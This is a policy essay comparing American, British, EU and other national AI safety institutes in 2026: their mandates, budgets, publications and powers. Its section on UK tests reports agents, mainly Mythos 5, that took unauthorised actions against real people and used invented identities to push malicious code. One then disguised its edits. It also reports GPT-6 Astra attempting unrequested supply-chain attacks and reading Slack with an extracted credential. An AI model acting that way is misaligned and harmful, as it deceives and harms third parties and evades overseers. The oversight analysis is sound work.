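The 2025 list shifted the centre's focus towards foreign competition. Its staff now had to measure how far ahead American AI was and check Chinese models for hidden dangers. SSTI reprinted the start of that list, and the department has changed little in it since, apart from replacing "AI" with "SI".

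The centre's task of resisting foreign regulation could conflict with its cooperation with Britain. Its testers worked with British testers on a Chinese model in July 2026, and the British government is considering a power to inspect AI companies. If Parliament granted that power, the centre's task list could require its staff to oppose it on behalf of American developers while its testers still needed their British colleagues' cooperation.

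### Who decided what in 2026

The White House removed Collin Burns in April 2026, after four days in charge, partly because it disliked Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said both that Fall had resigned and that the White House had reportedly ousted him. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and the centre still had no permanent head in early November.

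The centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website without explanation. A Wall Street Journal report, carried in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, said White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order. Nobody seems to have reported that the agreements ended.

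That order, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, directed the Treasury and two security agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well advanced models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when to share the results with developers and researchers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The voluntary access period of up to 30 days comes before the first release to "trusted partners", according to the Federation of American Scientists, so the public may have to wait longer.

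Some officials complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. OpenAI lobbied for the centre and wanted it to have more resources. The company may have valued the centre's technical skill, but it also had a commercial reason to prefer a civilian tester that could not stop a launch over security officials who might delay one. The new benchmark measures only hacking ability, so biological and chemical risks remain on the centre's list. A developer may therefore have to deal with two sets of testers.

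*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials completed the testing framework, which is still confidential, by its August deadline. CBS News found that neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results or reveal whether the developer took part. If one developer's model passed, another's failed and a third developer never submitted its model, all three could launch on the same day and customers couldn't tell which had passed. The public knows that the government reviewed OpenAI's Astra model because Sam Altman told a reporter.

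### Blocking a model through export law

On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further, using the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to require a licence for distributing a frontier model. The Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) called this a significant new use of export controls and identified the models as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The restriction limited access to citizens, and Anthropic then suspended access to Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

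The centre belongs to the same department, but it had little to do with the decision. Transformer reported that the centre's staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that Fall received a briefing on what the model could do. The outcome depended more on a contest for influence among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to help Anthropic reopen access. The centre also played only a minor part when the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it.

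This account was written without access to the officials' discussions, so the centre's test results could have changed an official's mind without any reporter hearing about it. But no one was obliged to consider a remedy the centre recommended.

Export controls are also a clumsy way to respond to a dangerous finding. If testers found that a model could help someone make a pathogen, a rule based on citizenship would keep the model from a Canadian hospital but leave it available to an American criminal. The developer might withdraw it from everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but that would be the developer's choice. Government testers who could work with the developer on a fix might solve the problem with far less disruption to its customers.

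### Which publications stopped

In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the new order. Testing continued in private. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but it had published at least two assessments since the June instruction.

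On 17 July NIST (2026) released the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had launched on 16 June. In the full report, CAISI (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, roughly level with the American model GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, in December 2025. GLM-5.2 also appeared to resist attacks better than other Chinese open models.

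Later in July, the centre and the British institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop cyber exploits during the tests. Any halt on assessments of Chinese models therefore lasted less than six weeks.

| Type of publication | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Tests of individual American models | The institute published some in 2024; NIST's list to June 2026 seems to contain none from after the first renaming |
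| Tests of Chinese models' capabilities and security | Continued until at least July 2026 |
| Tests of Chinese models for propaganda and censorship | Missing from the latest evaluations by August 2026, according to Khanna |
| Results under the June order | Never public, and nobody has to publish them |

The public had therefore stopped seeing the centre's results on American models long before June. In late November the centre's page still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment as its news, and the centre seems to have published no later model assessment by early December.

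Part of this pattern has an innocent explanation. The centre can test a Chinese open-weight model without permission and owes the developer no confidentiality, whereas an American company that lends an unreleased model can ask for discretion in return. Publishing an unfixed weakness could also help attackers. But neither reason explains why the findings on Chinese censorship disappeared. The administration's own AI Action Plan told the centre to research these models' political bias and publish its evaluations "as appropriate", a qualifier that lets officials stop publishing without openly breaking the instruction.

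Selective publication could mislead buyers even if every published finding were correct. A hospital comparing a Chinese model with an American one might find 21 pages about the first and nothing about the second, and could easily assume that the American model has no faults because none were published.

Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on 26 June that open findings help researchers and businesses, and asked officials to let the centre publish as much as possible. In August, Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A letter released that month by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) asked for the public standards and process behind decisions to limit access to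 models, and for an unclassified answer within 30 days.

Such letters are easy to ignore. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained in October that the Commerce Department hadn't formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) set a new deadline of 6 November. Her complaint covers the whole department, so it isn't evidence that officials were hiding anything about the centre. But if the department doesn't answer, a member of Congress has few other ways to find out why the centre stopped publishing something.

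### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the September accord with Trump. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) explained that the voluntary agreement provides for internal and external reviews and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord legally binding.

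Supporters argue that a voluntary accord works faster than regulation. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) says it "beats years of rulemaking" by agencies that move far more slowly than the technology. The timetable supports this, since the companies promised to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, about three months after signing, whereas the Illinois law doesn't require audits until 2028.

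But the companies could agree quickly partly because they left the hard questions unresolved. At a meeting on 3 December they also promised to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may start work a month before they have standards to audit against. Each company "will aim" to have a committee of its own board review compliance by the same date. These directors may be independent of the company's managers, but they still have a duty to its shareholders.

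Townhall also describes evaluators embedded inside the laboratories, who could watch a company's work as it happened. The milestones the White House announced in December mention only an internal team and an external auditor, and give the centre no role. By November the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor the companies. The centre could help a great deal by giving the auditors a common set of tests, since six companies with six different auditors may otherwise produce reports that nobody can compare.

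Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, became his AI czar, to coordinate federal efforts to keep the American lead. Developers might now reasonably be unsure whether to take a safety concern to Clayton's task force, the NSA, the Commerce Department or the centre, which is officially their main contact.

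### Closer to the president

Eight days after that announcement, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. If so, the White House had been helping to run it since about the time Burns left.

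In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees would alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

There is a serious argument for keeping the centre close to the White House, because a dependent institute that the president listens to may be more useful than an independent one whose reports reach him a week late. White House advisers shaped the June decision on Anthropic's models more than the centre did. A tester working alongside those advisers could have corrected a technical mistake before it became policy. A White House official also told The Information that the move was necessary because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

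Informal contact with the White House is part of the danger. Suppose the centre's testers estimate that a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and an adviser asks them to describe its abilities as "limited". If they comply, Congress will see only the final wording, and no official will have signed an instruction to change it. Staff could protect themselves by sending NIST a dated copy of their results before they brief anyone at the White House. The president would still get quick advice, and investigators could later compare that advice with the original results.

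Congress sets the centre's budget, so closeness to the president can help with funding only indirectly. The White House could ask Congress for more money or persuade other departments to lend staff. By November, the published figures showed little sign of either.

The Associated Press put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, while Transformer put its 2026 funding at about $15 million. These figures can both be right. Congress appropriated $10 million, and a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, adds $5 million a year. When the loan runs out, the centre's funding will fall back to $10 million unless Congress provides more, as bills now under discussion would.

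The two outlets also compared the centre with its British counterpart, which by their figures has roughly $80 million to $90 million. The American centre had the same $10 million in 2024, when it was testing much weaker models. A set of 20 unpublished software flaws for testing models' hacking ability costs $1 million to $2 million, or 10% to 20% of the centre's regular budget.

### A benchmark built with Scale AI

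With so little money, the centre has good reason to work with private companies. In February 2025 it signed a research agreement with Scale AI, which builds testing tools for governments and businesses. Under American law, an agency can contribute staff, equipment and services to such an agreement but can't pay its partner. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described the first result, a chemistry test called DualChem, shortly after the centre's second renaming.

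DualChem has 600 questions about subjects such as designing and making molecules. Most are "dual-use", meaning the answer could help with either a legitimate or a harmful project. Earlier tests concentrated on plainly harmful requests, which a model can refuse more easily. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly, while the best reached roughly 67%.

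More surprisingly, the models often recognised that a question might be dangerous and answered it anyway. Researchers expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship. A safety test that only counted correct answers would have missed this.

The partnership gave the government a test it might have struggled to build alone. It also gave Scale a valuable credential, and the company already promotes itself as the institute's first independent evaluator. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that Scale could "easily go build this over and over again" in other fields. If the centre took up that offer without considering other firms, one company could end up writing most of the government's tests.

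Two facts count against a charge of favouritism so far. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and it also signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, so Scale doesn't have exclusive access to the centre. But Fenkell traced the idea for the partnership to his company's contact with the institute in its early days. A smaller testing firm without such contacts might never have known it could propose something similar.

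A bigger worry is that Scale also sells testing services to private companies, and that Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of it in 2025. The 600 questions are secret because a developer that had them could inflate its model's score. Suppose someone leaked 204 of them to a developer whose model normally scored 50%. With those answers memorised, the model would score 67%, as high as the best models in Scale's own results. A leak of only 60 questions would raise the score to 55%, a difference few people would notice.

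Nobody has reported such a leak, but the centre shouldn't have to rely on its partner's good behaviour. It could keep part of the question set to itself and investigate if a model scored much better on the questions Scale had seen. It could also invite other firms to bid for the next benchmark and publish why it chose the winner.

Members of Congress from both parties raised a related concern in December 2023, before the institute had done much. Focus Technica's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* reported that they feared the institute would fund outside safety research of poor quality or with hidden methods. The agreement with Scale isn't a grant, but their remedy could apply to it too. Outside chemists could check a sample of the questions in confidence, and the centre could publish their findings without revealing the questions.

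### Survival or influence

The centre's history supports two views of its loose legal basis. On the more favourable view, the flexibility this gave the centre allowed it to survive. Lutnick could give Biden's institute a new name and purpose in a single announcement, and the Trump administration could then treat it as its own. Testing and research continued, and Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety in 2026. If a statute had tied the institute closely to Biden's priorities, a hostile administration might have left it open with no leader and nothing to do.

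It's hard to know whether the centre needed this flexibility to survive. A statute would have stopped Trump from abolishing it on his own, and Congress might have refused to abolish it for him. The centre had supporters in both parties and among the companies it tested. The record shows only that a body without a statute can outlast a change of president when enough powerful people want to keep it.

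The less favourable view is that the centre survived because it could be ignored. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. The article also notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their main 2026 models credit British testers with finding several vulnerabilities and mention none found by the centre. The centre may have found flaws that the companies left out of those documents, but if so, it missed out on public credit that might have helped it attract staff or money.

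The events of 2026 fit this second view better, but a statute that only established the centre would have prevented few of them. The president could still have removed its director unless the law required a good reason, and officials could still have stopped its reports unless the law required publication. The export controls rested on a separate law, and no statute can make a president take technical advice. Legal permanence would help the centre recruit people who want a stable job, which matters for a small technical body, but it wouldn't give the centre's findings any weight.

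The White House could give those findings more weight without Congress by promising to publish, within 90 days of each decision to restrict or clear a model, what the centre found and why officials agreed or disagreed. Security agencies could remove sensitive details first. The president could still overrule the testers but would have to give a reason, and the testers would have to defend their work if they turned out to be wrong.

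## The British institute and the EU's AI Office

The British institute has more than a hundred technical experts and publishes findings that embarrass large companies, but it can't compel anyone to do anything. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand documents, examine a model and fine its developer, but it gained these powers only in August 2026 and has so far used only the mildest of them.

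### A mandate that ministers can rewrite

No act of Parliament defines the British institute's job. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, a 2023 policy paper from DSIT, then the science department, set out its purpose. Ministers have since changed its name, scope and home without legislation.

Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, days after JD Vance's speech in Paris. In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would leave bias and freedom of speech to others, and a new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

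The change was smaller than the new name suggests. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Kyle's letter also kept the subject that produced the institute's most striking results of 2026, which was danger from the models themselves and not only from people who misuse them. A narrow reading of "security" would have excluded that subject.

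In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute worried that the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory was a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of frontier AI, which could bring their own security risks. But Kyle described the partnership as a way to assess what advanced AI can do in science. That is testing, so the criticism is mainly about what the British institute might do later.

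In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the science department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that moving responsibilities would create uncertainty and a loss of focus. The move gave the AI institute a shorter route to the prime minister, but the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* also put the Cabinet Office in charge of getting the civil service to adopt AI, so its ministers have some reason to dislike alarming test results.

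The institute is well funded for a body of its kind. AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, put its technical staff at "over a hundred". Later that month, the government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It isn't clear how many years the money will cover, but even spread over five, it would be about three times the American centre's regular budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) justified the wider security package partly by the confidence it would give investors.

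The institute still relies on voluntary agreements for access to models, and the US government may also influence that access. The October tests of the latest models followed "work with leading AI developers and the US Government", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

### Two tests of what agents will do

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the institute (AISI) noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Their explanation appeared in August in AISI's *Incident Report*.

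The test compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent must complete a hacking task. Seven models made 122 attempts in total. The testers left the internet open so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters to measure the most each model could do. In 10 of the 122 attempts, an agent took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

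| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rate of nine runs out of 43, or 21%, isn't a reliable estimate of the model's normal rate, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left messages on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task. Later agents found and reused the accounts and files it left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent.

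In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

The testers had made mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. The testers also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, and the behaviour continued for about three days because nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. But these mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour. In some runs, the agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. The institute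 can't yet say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

This is good evidence that a current model can try to deceive strangers without being told to, but it doesn't establish how often one would. It also shows that testers need supervision. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that existing security practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". He was talking about the government's own institute as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

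In September the institute reported on a similar test in which it simulated the open-source maintainers too, so that the agents couldn't deceive real people. The institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, again with the company's filters off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task.

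A broader simulation ranked the two models the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, and 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a credential and used it to read Slack messages. Both results can be right, because a model may behave better on everyday tasks and worse on a hard hacking task. The broader simulation is somewhat reassuring for a company that wants help with paperwork, but a maintainer of open-source software should worry more about the institute's result. When OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after launch, it noted that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

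### Who acted on the findings

The institute changed its work because of its findings. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. They now have to justify internet access for each test, and are adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. They also plan to have METR review the incident.

The government responded as well. In October it said it would consider how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses as part of its work on a cyber-security bill. At the end of November, Burnham asked the institute to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. But OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents of their own that summer, so ministers might have done much of this without the institute's reports.

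There is less evidence that the findings influenced the companies. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 25 days before the institute published its results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company strengthened its protections because Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability under OpenAI's safety framework. British testers may have given OpenAI their findings before the launch, and the companies' safety documents have credited them with finding vulnerabilities. The institute can therefore get some flaws fixed, but neither of these reports shows that it can get a launch postponed. In October, Narayan asked companies not to release systems whose risks they couldn't control, but he had no power to make them comply.

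### The missing bill

Governments have had several chances to give the institute legal powers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would get them, the minister replied that expert regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). A minister in the House of Lords gave much the same answer in October (Parallel Parliament). This approach works for a diagnostic tool, which a medical regulator can examine when hospitals start to use it, but not for an unreleased model that attacks third parties during a test, because nobody is using that model yet.

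In December 2025 one MP called the government's decision not to introduce an AI bill in that parliamentary session "profoundly disappointing" and asked for a stronger statutory remit for the institute (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). Narayan's update of 7 September 2026 listed plenty of funding and guidance but still no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026).

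*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", which commits him to little until ministers decide what is necessary.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government hopes to use in the meantime, mainly protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities. That protection could help them withstand an attack by an AI agent, but it would not give testers access to unreleased models. The proposed clause on inspecting AI companies and testing their platforms would come much closer to providing that access, if ministers adopt it.

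### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office has the legal basis that the British institute lacks. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act, a law that has applied in stages since 2024.

Every company that provides a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act identifies mainly by computing power, must also tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, these risks include biological weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

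Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to enforce these duties. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers, from mildest to most severe:

- **Information.** The office can demand technical documents, reports on a model and other evidence that the developer is following the law.
- **Evaluation.** The office can examine a model if the information isn't enough, or if its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts raises an alert. It can appoint outside experts to do this and request access to the model, including its source code.
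- **Measures.** The office can require a developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. In the most extreme case, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

The Commission can also make a developer's promises legally binding. For example, a developer under investigation might promise to let an outsider inspect its sandbox before every hacking test. If it dropped that promise a year later, as Anthropic dropped its commitment on pausing, it could face a penalty in the EU but not in Britain. The AI Act doesn't require approval before release, though, so the office may still learn of a danger only once a model is on sale.

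### What the simplification law left alone

In 2026 the EU simplified the AI Act without weakening these powers. The new law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. It postponed the rules on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. A new ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material applies from 2 December 2026.

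The delays help companies that build or use particular applications, but developers of frontier models got no extra time. The Omnibus therefore shows that a legislature can reduce the burden of AI rules without giving up safety testing.

However, the new law also gave the AI Office more work by making it supervise AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Staff may have to check whether chatbots tell users they are chatbots when they could be examining dangerous models. Christoph describes the unit for the most advanced models as small and says qualified outside evaluators are even scarcer. He cites a recommendation by the research group Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

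### The first requests

By early December, the office had apparently used only its power to request information. It prefers what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues", which it began before it could enforce anything. In its first formal requests, it asked more than 30 providers about their security and copyright practices, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

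The summer's incidents gave the office a harder case, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October. The office sent two requests each to OpenAI and Anthropic, and received their replies on 24 November (KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*). It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments.

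On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. There is no public sign that the office has used its new powers to examine a model, restrict one or fine a developer.

The AI Office may not have the power to punish the companies for these incidents. Lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Some argue that it covers only models already on the market, and the agents were still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU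 market, as happened with Hugging Face.

If the official is right, the office can't act against a badly built sandbox until something has escaped from it. KultureGeek offers a more useful reading, based on Article 55 of the Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks from developing them. Under this reading, officials could ask about a sandbox before a dangerous test begins. Legislators could settle the question by stating that the duty covers testing and internal use.

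### Dependence in London, concentration in Brussels

The main objection to the British design is that the institute depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. The government also wants to do business with them. When it announced the institute's new name, it announced a partnership with Anthropic on public services and scientific research, and said it wanted similar agreements with other companies. An official who finds something embarrassing about Anthropic may therefore have to explain it to colleagues who are negotiating with the company.

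The institute's reports are some evidence that it hasn't become lenient. In August it named Mythos 5 as the source of 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, but it could hardly have kept quiet, because members of the public had seen the malicious code and GitHub had to help clean up. The Astra report is better evidence of independence, because all the attacks took place in a simulation and the institute could have kept the results to itself.

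Companies may also withdraw voluntary cooperation for reasons beyond the institute's control. In September, for example, the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from British testers. Outsiders couldn't have distinguished a company complying with that request from one withholding a model to punish the institute for its August report. A legal right of access would require companies to share their models, but the American government could still press them not to. A developer given conflicting orders by the two governments might decide not to sell its model in Britain.

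Defenders of the British design can point to how much access it has secured. Companies let the institute's testers switch off safeguards, which they might resist if the same testers could fine them. The institute also published its account of the July incident within weeks, while the Commission waited until late November for OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers about theirs. That comparison is slightly unfair to the Commission, because the institute was investigating its own test and already had all the records.

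The EU has the opposite problem, because it concentrates so much power in one place. The AI Office helped develop the code of practice that developers can follow to comply, and it can also test models and investigate their developers. It is part of the Commission, which sets the fines. If the code proved too weak on test security, officials who punished a company for a failure the code allowed would be admitting their own mistake.

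The independent experts on the Scientific Panel are a partial safeguard, since they can raise alerts and carry out evaluations. Companies can also challenge fines in the EU's courts. Keeping testing and enforcement together may also make the rules technically sounder. I think the EU could keep both in one office but publish the panel's alerts, so that officials would have to explain any decision not to act on one.

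Critics also say the AI Act burdens European companies trying to catch up, while Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Both complaints could be partly right. The heaviest duties fall on the most advanced models, whose developers are mostly American. But more than 30 providers had to answer the first requests for information, so many companies besides the leading developers also face paperwork.

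The maximum fine also treats small companies much more harshly. It is €600 million, or 3% of annual turnover, for a company with turnover of €20 billion, but €15 million, or 75%, for one with turnover of €20 million. The Commission would be unlikely to impose anything close to that for a minor mistake, but an investor might still worry. A lower maximum for small companies would fix this without weakening the tests.

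In other ways, the EU's design helps newcomers. A European start-up deals with one enforcer for its general-purpose model, rather than the 27 national ones it deals with under the GDPR. The French developer Mistral AI signed the code of practice, while Meta, which is far richer, did not. That suggests a European challenger can afford to follow the code, although Mistral is much larger than most start-ups.

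### Britain, the EU and the United States in early December 2026

| | British institute | EU AI Office | US centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministers' decisions | The AI Act | Commerce Department's decisions |
| Main tasks | Tests and research on serious risks | Enforces rules for general-purpose models and can test them | National security tests, voluntary standards, contact with industry |
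| Access to models | By agreement | Legal right | By agreement |
| Publication | Selected results, including on American models | Apparently no test results yet | Some results on Chinese models; recent American results private |
| Power over releases | None | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None, though the Commerce Department has used export controls |
| Budget | Roughly $80–90 million in press reports, plus a promised £120 million | Part of the Commission's budget | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan |
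| Staff | Over 100 technical experts | A small unit for the most advanced models | About a dozen in autumn 2024 |
| Leadership | No protection in statute | Part of the Commission, with a lead scientific adviser | No protection in statute; an acting head in early November |

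## Other national institutes and the international network

Britain has persuaded American developers to share many models before release, and the EU can demand access by law. Most other governments with a safety institute can do neither, so their institutes depend more on one another.

### Four tasks in different mixtures

Governments ask these bodies to test models, write standards, help domestic industry or represent the country abroad. The Japan AI Safety Institute does some of each. It listed three objectives in an early report: to help the government with evaluation methods and standards, to act as a hub for companies and universities, and to build international consensus. The OECD's summary of the institute's work also includes building benchmarks and studying how to evaluate models, although in 2024 the institute had ruled out doing its own research and development.

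The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) aims to balance the "promotion of innovation" with reducing risk throughout a system's life, but doesn't say which comes first. The law behind Japan's national AI plan emphasises promotion. Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) translates the law's title as an act on the "Promotion of Research and Development, and deployment" of AI. Twelve ministries and agencies take part in the institute, which should make it hard for one minister to redirect, but its reports may be mild if all twelve have to accept them.

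Japan is also expanding its institute. A draft plan in December 2025 would have doubled the staff (Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025)). The prime minister has since indicated plans for a staff of about 200, roughly the size of the British institute, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*.

South Korea has gone further than Japan, Britain or the United States by giving its AI safety institute a basis in statute. Its AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, names an AI safety research institute and allows the science minister to run one. The act doesn't require the minister to do so, however, and doesn't guarantee the institute a budget.

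Singapore made an existing research body, the Digital Trust Centre, its AI safety institute. The Centre had received $37 million in 2022. The institute has recently worked on how to test whole AI systems instead of models alone. A bank's chatbot, for example, combines a model with the bank's own documents, filters and software, and any of these can fail. This work suits Singapore because its companies mostly build on models made by others.

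Canada set aside C$50 million for its institute, which has published advice on how much evaluators should reveal about their tests. Unlike most of these countries, Canada has a sizeable AI developer of its own, Cohere, so the institute could have to report poor test results for a national champion.

India announced its institute in January 2025 and planned to divide the research among universities. A few months earlier, Araujo and colleagues had noted that India's debate about AI centred on health, education and agriculture. They thought a second wave of institutes that looked at AI's benefits as well as its safety might appeal to developing countries.

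China has no obvious equivalent. Araujo and colleagues looked at a Chinese AI Safety Network in 2024 and found little government involvement, no website in Chinese, and projects that its members might have carried out anyway. In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions went to Paris to present another body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, as China's counterpart to the institutes abroad. The association can represent China at conferences, but this doesn't show that it can test a Chinese developer's unreleased model.

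### Why a country without a frontier developer might want one

Frontier models can harm countries that have not built any. Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australian officials had no say in how OpenAI ran its agents, but they needed someone who could work out what this one had done and whether it might do it again.

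An institute can also ask questions that a foreign tester would overlook. Suppose Kenya's health ministry is choosing a model to answer patients' questions in Kiswahili. It needs to know how often each model recommends a dangerous dose, and a British report on the models' hacking ability won't help much with that. A small team could find out in a few weeks using ordinary paid access.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports similar advice from France's institute for testers with little money. The institute advises them to decide first whose decision the test will inform and which results would change that decision, then to start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something.

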